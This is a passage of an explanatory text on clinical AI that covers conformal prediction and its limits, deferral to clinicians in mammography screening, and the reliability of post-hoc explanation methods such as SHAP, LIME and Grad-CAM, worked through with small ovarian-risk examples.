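Dividing patients into ever smaller groups can't produce a useful guarantee for each individual without further assumptions, as Vovk proved in a version of a result by Lei and Wasserman. Suppose a method guarantees every individual at least a 90% chance that the list includes the correct diagnosis, however the patients' data and outcomes are distributed. Then for almost any patient whose exact measurements never recur, it must list each possible diagnosis at least 90% of the time. With two possible diagnoses, the average list has at least 1.8 entries, and with nine, at least 8.1.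 If the method predicts a measured quantity instead, its intervals are usually infinitely long.

This is because no past patient had exactly this woman's measurements. Doctors assume, usually sensibly, that women with nearly the same measurements have nearly the same risk, but a method that makes no assumptions can't do so. Patients described only by a few yes-or-no answers are an exception, because many have the same answers.

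Barber and colleagues weakened the requirement to 95% coverage (the share of lists or intervals that contain the truth) in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. A crude way to meet it is to cut the overall error rate to 0.5%, because even if all the errors fell on one such group, its error rate would be at most 5%. This makes the intervals very wide, but Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better. A method can still guarantee coverage for a limited collection of groups, such as patients who resemble each other in a stated way. Someone has to choose those groups, which is the reference class problem again.

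### How personal the list is

Banerji and colleagues want clinical AI tools to use conformal prediction. In their example of a patient with a headache, the tool would return a list of possible causes instead of a single diagnosis. A long list means the doctor needs more information, and a short one supports a confident diagnosis. Developers can also give serious conditions extra weight, so that a brain bleed, for example, stays on the list even when it is unlikely.

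These are advantages over one answer with an unexplained 95% beside it. But Banerji and colleagues also write that the method gives a "rigorous assessment of uncertainty for each individual", and Vovk's theorem rules that out if it means a guarantee for each individual. Although the method produces a list for each patient, the 90% rate holds only across the group. A list can also be short without good evidence behind it. If a model gives high probabilities to wrong answers for women with endometriosis, and few of these women are in the calibration set, they will get short, wrong lists. Several of the same researchers were more guarded two years later in *Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence* (Chakraborti, Banerji and colleagues, 2025), which calls the statistical frameworks for rigorous personal assessments "currently incomplete".

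Distribution shift is another problem because it breaks exchangeability. Suppose the cancer centre's lists are used at a hospital where 700 of 1,000 women have malignant masses. If the lists still include the right diagnosis for 97% of benign masses and 78% of malignant ones, overall coverage falls from 90% to 84%. Calibrating each diagnosis separately would prevent this failure, since the guarantee would no longer depend on how common each diagnosis is. It wouldn't help if a new scanner changed the images. Banerji and colleagues report that COVID-19 set off so many false sepsis alarms that some hospitals switched their alert systems off. Lists calibrated on patients from 2019 would have lost their guarantee then too.

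### Results on medical data

Most studies do reach their target. Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested several methods on more than 242,000 photographs of the retina from 32 datasets. With a target of 90%, conformal lists contained the right answer for 86% to 95% of photographs, depending on the disease and the model. The calibration photographs were a random fifth of the test collection, so they were more or less guaranteed to be exchangeable with the rest. A hospital that calibrates on last year's patients can't be sure that its new patients are exchangeable with them. Jebeli and colleagues didn't examine how long the lists were, or whether results were worse for some groups of patients.

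When a model moves to a new place, recalibrating it on local cases can restore coverage. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* describes a classifier that researchers recalibrated on 1,000 images from an outside dataset and tested on another 1,000. Coverage was 90.2% for a target of 90% and 94.6% for a target of 95%. At the 95% target, 6.4% of the lists named more than one cell type, whereas none had on the original test images. The lists therefore reflected the greater difficulty of the new images, but someone first had to label 1,000 of those images for the recalibration.

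A method can reach high coverage while almost never indicating that a case is uncertain. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) compared five methods on images of organs. Two of them reached 93.21% coverage while giving a single answer for almost every image and more than one answer for only 10 of 17,778. Those 10 lists included the right organ six times for one method and four times for the other, though 10 images are too few for a precise estimate. An adaptive version gave several answers for 7% of images and had at least 94% coverage at every list length. Another method gave no answer for 18% of images and had only 80.5% coverage.

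Higher coverage makes the lists longer. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a study of lung cancer, set its coverage target at 80% because 90% or 95% would have given many more patients both labels, "responder" and "non-responder". In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, the lists reliably included the right category of abnormal cell but often added categories that a panel of experts considered unlikely. Improving the model helps more than improving how the lists are made. *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026) found that more accurate models tended to produce shorter lists at the same coverage.

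Conformal prediction has been used less with models built on patient records, such as the ovarian one. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) describes this use as limited.

### Withholding an answer

A hospital can treat any list with two or more diagnoses as a reason to pass the case to a clinician. More often, developers skip the list and set a cut-off on the model's confidence. Below the cut-off, the system abstains. To choose it, they run the model on past cases, sort them by confidence and count the errors. These figures are invented:

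| Model's confidence | Cases | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 400 | 4 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 300 | 21 |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 200 | 35 |
| Below 0.70 | 100 | 40 |

If the system answers all 1,000 cases, 10% of its answers are wrong. With a cut-off of 0.70, it answers 900 and gets 6.7% wrong, and with 0.85, it answers 700 and gets 3.6% wrong. A hospital that will accept a 5% error rate might choose 0.85 and have clinicians handle the other 300. It should then check the error rate on new cases, because it chose the cut-off that looked good on these.

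The share of cases a system can answer varies greatly between diseases. Jebeli and colleagues measured the largest share of photographs a system could answer while getting no more than 5% of those answers wrong. For glaucoma, the best figure was 60.8%. For diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, it was 6.0%, so a clinician would still have to look at 94% of the photographs. Both figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-offs using the test photographs themselves.

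The result also depends on how confidence is measured. The glaucoma figure came from showing the model 20 slightly altered copies of each photograph and measuring how much its output varied. The share was 43.7% when confidence was measured by the model's top probability, and 17.5% when it was measured by disagreement between five trained versions of the model's final layer. For diabetic retinopathy, however, the altered-copies method ranked errors worse than top probability did. Because no measure was best in every case, a hospital has to test them on the disease of interest.

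An overall error limit of 5% can mislead when a disease is rare. If 5% of the people screened have it, a program that always answers "healthy" stays within the limit but misses every case. Hospitals should therefore set separate limits for missed disease and false alarms.

### Learning when to defer

Breast screening suits this approach because radiologists read huge numbers of mammograms and most are normal. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) describes a system with two cut-offs. The system classed a mammogram as normal by itself if it scored below the lower cut-off, and warned of possible cancer if it scored above the upper one. Mammograms that scored in between went to a radiologist, who did not see the system's result.

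The simulation used past mammograms from the German screening programme. At two screening sites that had supplied no training data, the AI alone was less accurate than the average radiologist, with a sensitivity of 84.6% against 87.2% and a specificity of 91.3% against 93.4%. Combining the AI with the radiologist raised sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0 over the radiologist alone, and the system correctly cleared 63% of the mammograms as normal. The AI could improve the result despite being less accurate overall because it decided only the cases it was good at, where its AUROC was 0.982, compared with 0.951 on all cases.

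The data included only cancers that screening had found, so the study couldn't show how the system handles cancers that both human readers missed. The study also assumed that radiologists would accept every warning. Vara, the company that developed the system, paid for the study.

A confidence cut-off doesn't account for how well the clinician would do on the same case. If the AI is right on 70 of 100 mammograms with a middling score, passing them to radiologists helps if the radiologists would be right on 85, but does harm if they would be right on only 60. CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, learns when to pass a case on from past cases, using the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the true answer for each. It estimates how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each score, smoothing across neighbouring scores because there may be few cases at any one score. It then passes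 a new case to a clinician if clinicians do better at that score. The hospital chooses how to weigh sensitivity against specificity. CoDoC doesn't use the image or alter the AI, so it can work with a commercial product that the hospital has no right to modify.

In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 British women. They compared it with the standard British procedure, in which two people read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. CoDoC detected about as many cancers and cut human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. The researchers report 25% fewer false positives, but specificity in their table rises from 96.1% to 96.9%, which means false positives fell by about a fifth.

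In an American dataset with a different AI, specificity rose from 84.5% to 90.9% while sensitivity stayed at 96.7%. That test included only about 30 cancers, so the sensitivity estimate is imprecise. For British women over 70, the AI had clearly lower specificity than the radiologist. CoDoC deferred more of these cases, although it wasn't given the women's ages, and this recovered much, but not all, of the lost specificity.

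Deferring to clinicians can't help when they have nothing to add to the program's reading. Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC with five commercial programs that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using data from Dhaka. It reduced false positives by 5–15% for three of the programs but brought no improvement for the two most accurate. Even a more flexible version of the rule, given the unfair advantage of training on the test answers, gained almost nothing. A hospital can run the same check on its own past cases before it pays for a deferral system.

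All the CoDoC results come from workflows simulated on past data. Google DeepMind (2023) called the setting "hypothetical" in its announcement, and Dvijotham and colleagues write that prospective studies are needed to confirm the benefit. AI has since entered routine screening in Germany, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes. Routine use tests deferral only if the AI decides some cases alone, rather than advising radiologists who still read every mammogram.

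### The cases that reach the clinician

Abstention sends clinicians the cases the model is most likely to get wrong. In the table of 1,000 cases, the 300 below the 0.85 cut-off include 75 of the model's 100 errors. Many of these cases will be hard for people too. Suppose clinicians reading all 1,000 cases would make 80 errors, 52 of them on these 300 and 28 on the other 700. A hospital that applied the clinicians' overall error rate of 8% to the 300 cases would expect 24 errors from them and 25 from the model, for a total of 49. The actual total would be 77, because the clinicians would make 52 errors rather than 24. That is only three fewer errors than if clinicians read every case, although they would have 70% fewer cases to read.

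The two mammography simulations avoid this mistake because they used the decisions radiologists had made on the cases the system would have passed to them. But those radiologists were reading the usual mix of cases. If six women in 1,000 have cancer and the system correctly clears 630, the radiologist is left with six cancers in 370 women, nearly three times the usual rate. Radiologists may read differently when cancer is that much more common, and we can't tell from their past decisions in which direction.

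The share of reading time saved is also smaller than the share of cases cleared. If a clear mammogram takes half a minute to read and a difficult one takes two minutes, clearing 630 of 1,000 mammograms (63%) saves only about 30% of the reading time.

Passing cases to a clinician creates less work for clinicians when they and the model find different things difficult. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system that grades liver scarring and chooses between the model and the radiologist for each patient. The radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the model was better at early scarring. The system needed a radiologist for only 8% to 26% of patients, and many of those cases may have been fairly easy for a radiologist.

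## Explaining one output of a risk model or image classifier

A doctor who has decided how far to rely on the estimate of 0.14 may still ask why the model gave it, and she could mean several things by that. She may want to know which of the patient's findings the model used, or what would have to be different for the estimate to fall below 0.10. She may want evidence of whether the estimate is right. Or she may want to know what is causing the disease, so that she can do something about it.

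Most explanation methods are post-hoc, meaning a second program produces the explanation after the model has given its output. These methods can help show what the model used and what would change its output. None can establish that the output is right or identify what causes the disease, although people often use them as if they could.

### Dividing a risk among the findings

To keep the arithmetic small, suppose the ovarian model uses only two yes-or-no findings: whether the mass contains solid tissue, and whether the blood marker CA125 is raised. It gives these risks:

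| | CA125 normal | CA125 raised |
|---|---|---|
| No solid tissue | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Solid tissue | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The 58-year-old woman has both solid tissue and raised CA125. Solid tissue alone adds 0.04 to the risk with neither finding, and raised CA125 alone adds 0.02, but together they add 0.12. Because each finding adds more when the other is present, there is no single correct figure for how much each contributed.

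One common method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), replaces the model with a much simpler formula that should give similar outputs for patients like the one in question.

1. Make many altered copies of the patient's record, for instance by removing findings at random.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are most like the real record.
4. Fit a formula that adds a fixed amount for each finding, and report those amounts.

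If all four combinations in the table count equally, the fitted formula adds 0.07 for solid tissue and 0.05 for raised CA125. If each altered finding halves a copy's weight, the amounts become 0.08 and 0.06. Whoever sets up LIME has to choose the weighting, and the patient's record doesn't show which choice is right. The formula is also only an approximation, and the equally weighted version puts the woman's own risk at 0.125 instead of 0.14.

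SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It starts from a comparison patient, here a woman with neither finding and a risk of 0.02. It then gives her the real patient's findings one at a time and records how much the risk rises at each step. Since the order matters, SHAP averages over all possible orders:

| Order | Rise from solid tissue | Rise from CA125 |
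|---|---|---|
| Solid tissue first | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| CA125 first | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The two shares add up to 0.12, which is exactly the difference between 0.14 and 0.02. With n findings, the share of finding i is

share of i = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [risk with S and i − risk with S]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other findings, and s is the number of findings in S. With two findings, SHAP gives the same amounts as the equally weighted LIME formula, but with more findings the two methods usually differ. The number of sets also grows quickly. For the 40 variables that COMPOSER, the sepsis model, takes in, there are more than a trillion combinations, so programs usually estimate the shares from a sample or exploit the model's structure.

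Without the solid tissue, the model's risk estimate for this patient would fall by 0.10, from 0.14 to 0.04. A doctor who reads that solid tissue accounts for 0.07 of the risk might expect the estimate to fall only to 0.07. Both the 0.07 share and the 0.10 fall are correct. The share is an average that includes a case in which CA125 is normal, which isn't true of this patient, while the fall is calculated with her actual CA125.

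The shares also depend on the comparison patient. If she already has solid tissue, her risk is 0.06, and giving her the real patient's solid tissue changes nothing. The shares become 0 for solid tissue and 0.08 for CA125, although the real patient and the model are the same. A doctor who saw only the 0 could easily think the model had not used the solid tissue. In practice, SHAP programs average over many comparison patients, so the doctor needs to know which patients were used.

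Both methods can also run the model on patients who could not exist, such as a woman whose solid area is larger than the mass that contains it. The model's outputs for such unfamiliar inputs may be meaningless, but the methods still use them in the explanation.

### Heatmaps, altered inputs and similar cases

For images, the most familiar explanation is a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the regions with the most influence on a finding. Grad-CAM is a popular way to make one. On one of the networks that Chapagai and colleagues trained to read chest X-rays, it works like this:

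1. The network reduces the X-ray to a grid of 10 by 10 squares, with 1,024 feature numbers for each square.
2. For a chosen finding, such as fluid around the lung, Grad-CAM multiplies each feature number by the weight it carries for that finding and adds up the results, which gives one number per square.
3. It sets negative numbers to zero, stretches the grid over the X-ray and colours it.

In this kind of network, the average of the 100 numbers from step 2 equals the network's score for the finding, apart from a constant, so the heatmap is closely tied to the calculation. It shows where the evidence is, but a bright patch at the bottom of the lung could come from fluid, a tube or the grain of the image. The smooth colours also suggest more precision than a grid of 100 squares has. Each square's numbers can depend on parts of the X-ray well outside it.

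A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would change the output. A program tries permitted changes and keeps the smallest one that moves the model's output across the threshold. For the 58-year-old, changing either finding would be enough. The model would put her risk at 0.04 without solid tissue and at 0.06 with normal CA125, which anyone can check by running it. For images, *Position Paper* (Fan, 2025) describes work in which a second network redraws an X-ray until the classifier's answer changes from "diseased" to "healthy". If the redrawn image differs from the original in several ways, someone still has to work out which difference mattered.

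Other methods show similar past cases. The program converts the new image into the network's feature numbers, finds the stored images with the closest numbers, and displays them with their diagnoses. A radiologist can then judge whether the resemblance is medically relevant. If all five of the closest X-rays came from portable machines, the network may be responding to the type of machine rather than to disease. But the display doesn't identify which feature made the cases similar. The network's features can also leave out something important, as did the features that failed to separate cats from dogs.

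| Method | What the model used | What would change its output |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | An approximation near this patient | An approximation, for small changes |
| SHAP | Shares relative to chosen comparison patients | Not in general |
| Heatmap | The location of the evidence, not its nature | No |
| Counterfactual | Only the inputs it changed | Yes, for the changes tried |
| Similar cases | Which cases have similar features | No |

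Fan points out that none of these methods shows how reliable the explained output is, and proposes that developers build explanations that also describe the output's uncertainty and its sources.

### Heatmaps that ignore the model

A faithful explanation identifies what determined the output. Faithfulness is hard to check because nobody knows the true reasons for the output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heatmaps without needing to know those reasons. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that depends on that learning should change.

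Guided backpropagation, one method for explaining an image classifier's output, traces a score back to the pixels and discards negative signals on the way. Its heatmaps stayed the same however much of the network researchers randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a trained model. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines this method with Grad-CAM, also failed the randomisation test.

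Grad-CAM itself passed, as did the plain gradient, which measures how much the score changes when a pixel changes slightly. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, had mixed results. A viewer could still make out the bird from a photograph in its output after much of the network was random, but the pixels the method marked as counting for or against the answer no longer matched its earlier results.

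In another test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, so the labels no longer had any link to the pictures. Some heatmaps still outlined the object convincingly. If the images had been CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, a doctor might have mistaken the heatmaps for medical reasoning.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that the results depend on the task. Even guided backpropagation passed when the pictures contained two objects and only one determined the label. A method may therefore fail partly because the pictures contain only one thing to highlight. Passing the test also proves little. Chapagai and colleagues ran it on both of their X-ray classifiers, and the Grad-CAM heatmaps changed almost completely once the final layer was randomized, but those heatmaps were still nearly useless for spotting errors, as described below.

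### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists

Heatmaps can also be tested by checking whether they mark the place where a radiologist sees the disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) tested seven methods this way on ten common findings. Radiologists outlined each finding, and other radiologists located the same findings to provide a human score for comparison. All seven methods did worse than the radiologists (Ridley, *Solving the 'black box'*). For Grad-CAM, the gap was widest when findings were small or had complicated shapes. Its heatmaps were more accurate when the model was more confident.

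Chapagai and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same Stanford X-rays with newer classifiers. The heatmap's hottest point fell inside the outlined area for 58% of findings with a convolutional network, the usual design for images, and for 38% with a vision transformer, a newer design. Radiologists who marked a single point placed it inside the area 89% of the time. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), which uses the same outlines to test language models that accept images, treats the radiologists' score as an upper limit because two experts rarely mark exactly the same place.

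Some reference data are weaker, such as the boxes drawn on the NIH X-rays. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) notes that a single radiologist drew each box after seeing the name of the finding, so nobody checked the boxes independently.

Some evidence also favours the heatmaps. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues tracked the eyes of five radiologists in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021). By one measure, Grad-CAM heatmaps matched where a radiologist looked about as well as another radiologist's gaze did.

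A heatmap can agree with radiologists without being faithful, that is, without showing which parts of the image the classifier used. If a classifier detects pneumonia from the metal marker in the corner of an X-ray, a faithful heatmap highlights the corner and gets a low localisation score. A heatmap that highlighted the lung would score well but mislead readers about what the classifier used. A low score could therefore mean that the heatmap is wrong, that the classifier is using the wrong evidence, or both.

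### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method on the same output, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the output.

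The researchers then measured agreement on those points. Suppose one method ranks the woman's top three findings as solid tissue, CA125 and age, and another ranks them as solid tissue, age and size of the mass. Two of the three findings are in both lists, so feature agreement is 2/3. Only solid tissue is in the same position in both, so rank agreement is 1/3.

The researchers applied six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to models built on four collections of non-medical data. One model was a neural network that used seven inputs to sort criminal defendants into high and low risk of reoffending. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the inputs by importance tended to run in opposite directions for several defendants. The methods disagreed more on news articles, where each word counts as an input. For most pairs, less than a tenth of the top 11 words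 held the same rank in both lists.

For photographs, how closely the explanation methods agreed depended on whether they scored patches of the image or single pixels. LIME and SHAP, which scored patches, had a correlation of 0.90 with each other. Two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

Explanation methods can also disagree about X-ray classifiers. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each explanation concentrated on the chest. For the convolutional network, Grad-CAM and SHAP gave correlated results (0.66 to 0.79), while LIME's correlation with either ranged from 0.06 to 0.45. For the transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed fairly well, but Grad-CAM differed from both.

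When Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and engineers conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, 86% of the answers amounted to either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or not knowing. Some conflicting explanations can all be correct. In the two-finding example, solid tissue gets 0.07, 0.10 or 0, and each figure is the correct answer to a different question. This becomes a problem when the screen shows a bar labelled "importance" and nobody has said which question it answers.

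*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that explanation methods agree more. This may make a model easier to describe, but it doesn't show that the explanations are right, because two methods can agree and both be wrong about how the model reached its output.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that no method in a large family can end these arguments.

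The result covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. In a complete method, the shares add up to the difference between the patient's output and the comparison output, as 0.07 and 0.05 add up to 0.12. In a linear method, roughly, if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, each input's share is the sum of its shares in those two models. The result also requires a moderately rich class of models, meaning models, such as neural networks, that are flexible enough to behave one way near a patient and another way elsewhere.

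A simple case shows why this causes trouble. Two models estimate risk from the size of the solid area alone:

| Solid area | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mm (comparison patient) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 20 mm (this patient) | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 25 mm | 0.20 | 0.09 |

With only one input, that input must receive the whole difference, so its share is 0.12 in both models. A doctor can't use the 0.12 to work out whether a slightly larger solid area would raise the estimate, because it would in one model but not in the other. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that complete and linear methods can do no better than random guessing on questions of this kind, including whether a model relies on a spurious feature.

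The theorem shows only that such models exist, so a given hospital model may not be one of them. A linear model is not one of them, because its slope is the same everywhere and the share therefore reveals the slope. For very small changes, the gradient gives the right answer by definition. The theorem also doesn't cover LIME, because LIME's amounts needn't add up to the output, but that is no evidence that LIME works better.

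The most useful alternative to inferring the answer from shares is to run the model again. If the doctor wants to know what the estimate would be at 25 millimetres, she can enter 25. Bilodeau and colleagues found that repeated runs like this can outperform more complicated methods once the question is precise. A doctor who doubts the sonographer's measurement can enter a corrected value and see whether the estimate still exceeds 0.10.

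*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution to single inputs also fails for very simple models when one group of inputs is correlated. It proposes attributing the output to groups of inputs instead. In the two-finding example, a grouped explanation could give 0.04 to solid tissue, 0.02 to CA125 and 0.06 to having both, which matches the table exactly.

Correlated inputs can make an explanation unstable. The two versions of the ovarian model have equal AUROCs, but a faithful ranking puts the blood marker first in one and the solid area first in the other, so retraining could reverse the explanation without affecting the model's accuracy. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by independent researchers, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that no ranking of such inputs can be at once faithful to each model, stable from one model to the next, and complete, and that for a closely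 correlated pair the order is effectively a coin flip. They propose averaging the shares over many trained models, which gives a steadier answer but describes the average model rather than the one the hospital uses.

### Using a heatmap to check one finding

Many hospitals would accept less than a full explanation. If the heatmap for a wrong finding tended to look wrong, a doctor could use it as a warning. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and Hanoi, using two classifiers that each made 303,768 yes-or-no decisions.

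They scored how sensible a heatmap looks by dividing the share of its heat that fell on the chest by the share of the X-ray that the chest occupied. If 90% of the heat falls on a chest that fills 60% of the X-ray, the score is 1.5. A heatmap spread evenly over the X-ray scores 1. Before the analysis, they predicted that heatmaps for wrong findings would score lower than those for correct ones, and that adding the score to the classifier's confidence would help detect errors at the new hospitals.

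For the convolutional network, typical scores were between 1.55 and 1.67 at all three sites, for correct and wrong findings alike. The table shows how well each signal separated its correct findings from its wrong ones, as an AUROC:

| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap score | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Confidence | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

For the transformer, the heatmap score was between 0.52 and 0.54 at every site. The researchers then built an error detector at the NIH from the classifier's confidence and how much its output changed when they mirrored the X-ray. Adding the heatmap score to this detector made hardly any difference, and the results rule out an AUROC improvement of more than about 0.01 for either classifier at any site.

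In Hanoi, adding the score made the convolutional network's detector worse. At the NIH, after accounting for confidence, findings with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more likely to be wrong, so the detector learned to treat them that way. In Hanoi, the opposite was true. Even there, keeping the half of the findings with the most concentrated heatmaps reduced the share of wrong ones only from 57% to 50%, less than half the reduction from selecting by confidence.

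Chapagai and colleagues offer a plausible reason. A confident false finding, like a correct one, comes from strong apparent evidence in the chest. Their score is crude, because it would count a heatmap over the wrong lung as sensible, while a radiologist would notice the error. They didn't test radiologists, so an expert might still learn something from the pictures. The study does show that this automatic check fails, which undermines the usual reassurance that a finding must be right because the model "looked at" the lungs.

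### Why the model's reasons are not the disease's causes

A doctor or patient given a perfectly faithful explanation might want to act on it by changing whatever raised the predicted risk. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explainable AI in Healthcare* that explanations of ordinary prediction models can't support this, because the models learn which things occur together, not which cause which.

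They demonstrated the problem with simulated patients, using causes they had set themselves. In the simulation, smoking causes high blood pressure, which causes kidney disease. Age and diabetes also cause kidney disease. Diabetes leads doctors to prescribe insulin, which has no effect on the kidneys. Age and kidney disease make people more likely to be in hospital, and the model received data only on hospital patients. The data included their smoking status, blood pressure, age and insulin prescriptions, but not whether they had diabetes.

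The model was good, with an AUROC of 0.80 and sound calibration on 100,000 new simulated patients. These were the results from SHAP:

| Input | True role in the simulation | What SHAP showed |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin | No effect | Strongest influence, raising the risk |
| Age | Raises the risk | Lowers the risk |
| Smoking | Raises the risk through blood pressure | Weakest influence |

SHAP had worked correctly. Insulin was the model's best evidence of diabetes because the diagnosis was missing. Young people in hospital were more likely to have kidney disease than older people, who were more often there for other reasons. Smoking added little to the prediction once the model had the patient's blood pressure. But a doctor who read the table as medical advice might stop a diabetic patient's insulin.

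An input can affect a model's output even if it has no connection with the disease. Suppose one laboratory's machine reads CA125 ten units too high, and the ovarian model learns to subtract ten for samples from that laboratory. An explanation would then correctly attribute part of the woman's risk to the laboratory's name, because the model uses the name to correct her CA125 reading.

These examples also weaken the case for judging a model by whether its explanations make medical sense. The X-ray study found wrong outputs with sensible explanations, and here an accurate model has explanations that look absurd. A strange explanation is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a fault. Carriero and colleagues add that the warning applies equally to interpretable models, whose calculation a person can follow directly. Finding out what an intervention would do requires a randomised trial or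 a study designed to estimate that one effect.

### Auditing many cases

The best argument for these methods comes from developers and researchers who examined many explanations at once. To learn how a network recognised which hospital an X-ray came from, Zech and colleagues averaged its heatmaps over a sample of images. The corners stood out, and the researchers found the metal token by looking at individual heatmaps. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee also used explanation methods to find suspicious features in their COVID-19 classifiers.

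In 2023, DeGrave and colleagues examined five classifiers meant to tell melanoma from harmless lookalikes. They generated counterfactual versions of skin images and asked dermatologists to describe what had changed. The classifiers used the lesion's pigment pattern, as dermatologists do, but also the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

An explanation method can be good enough for an audit but too unreliable for one patient. Suppose a heatmap highlights the marker in 60 of 100 X-rays if the classifier relies on it, and in 10 of 100 if it doesn't. An auditor who looks at 100 heatmaps can easily tell which is true. If the classifier does rely on the marker, a doctor who looks at one heatmap still has a 40% chance of seeing nothing suspicious. The auditor can also test a suspicion, as DeGrave, Janizek and Lee did when they swapped the markers between X-rays.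 Looking at many heatmaps only helps if the method responds to the model, because a thousand heatmaps from a method like guided backpropagation could all have the same fault.

A theoretical result also supports such audits. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, proved that a sound model and a flawed one can have identical accuracy, calibration and conformal coverage on the test data. To apply their construction to the ovarian model, suppose it has an input for the scanner's software version, which is 0 at every test hospital. A large weight on that input doesn't affect any test result, because it is always multiplied by 0. After a software update the input becomes 1, and every estimate is wrong. Someone who inspects the weights can find the fault before the update.

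As Shakhovska and colleagues make clear, the proof shows that such pairs of models exist, not that they are common. It also applies only to tests on ordinary samples of patients. A tester who changed the software version from 0 to 1 would find the fault without looking inside the model, but would first have to think of trying that change. Explanations can suggest what to try.

A hospital could also watch for changes in a model's explanations over time. In the X-ray study, the convolutional network's heatmaps were less concentrated on the chest at Stanford than at the NIH for five of the six findings compared, so a drop in concentration could be a sign that the patients or images have changed. The transformer's heatmaps were more concentrated at Stanford, and in Hanoi their concentration rose for some findings and fell for others. After noticing a change, the hospital would still have to check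 the model's outputs against diagnoses to learn whether it had become less accurate.

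## Choosing a readable model, or relying on tests without an explanation

Post-hoc explanations are a poor way to judge one output, so a developer might avoid them. The developer could build an interpretable model, whose own calculation a person can read, or keep the black box, test it thoroughly and offer no explanation. Some ethicists object to the second option because they think doctors owe patients reasons.

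### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model for every patient, the hospital could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of patients is wrong for the other 10%, and a doctor can't tell which group her patient is in.

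Even an explanation that reproduces the outputs can give the wrong reasons. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula to the scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending. The formula included race, and they claimed that COMPAS depended on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, because criminal history and age correlate with race in the data and could produce the same scores.

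Her argument applies to explanations that approximate the model, as LIME's formula does. It doesn't apply to rerunning the model with one finding changed, which gives the model's exact output. An approximation can also be useful. Sune Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, reports the reply that the ideal gas law helps people understand real gases even though it simplifies them. Unlike physicists using the gas law, though, doctors have no guide to when a LIME formula becomes inaccurate.

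### Additive models and rule lists

An additive model gives each finding an amount and adds the amounts up, usually as log-odds:

log-odds = baseline + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + amounts for selected pairs of findings

Each f is a curve fitted to the data, so the risk can stay flat until age 50 and then rise. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

The two-finding ovarian model from the previous section fits this form. The baseline is −3.89, solid tissue adds 1.14, raised CA125 adds 0.71, and having both adds another 0.22. For the 58-year-old woman, who has both findings, the total is −1.82, which is a risk of 0.14. Without the extra 0.22, her risk would be about 0.12. The model calculates her risk from these numbers, so nobody has to estimate each finding's contribution afterwards.

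A rule list is a series of if-then statements, of which the first that applies decides the answer. For the same two findings, a single rule reproduces the hospital's advice: if the mass has solid tissue and CA125 is raised, refer; otherwise, don't. Programs that build such lists look for the one with the lowest value of

share of training patients misclassified + λ × number of rules

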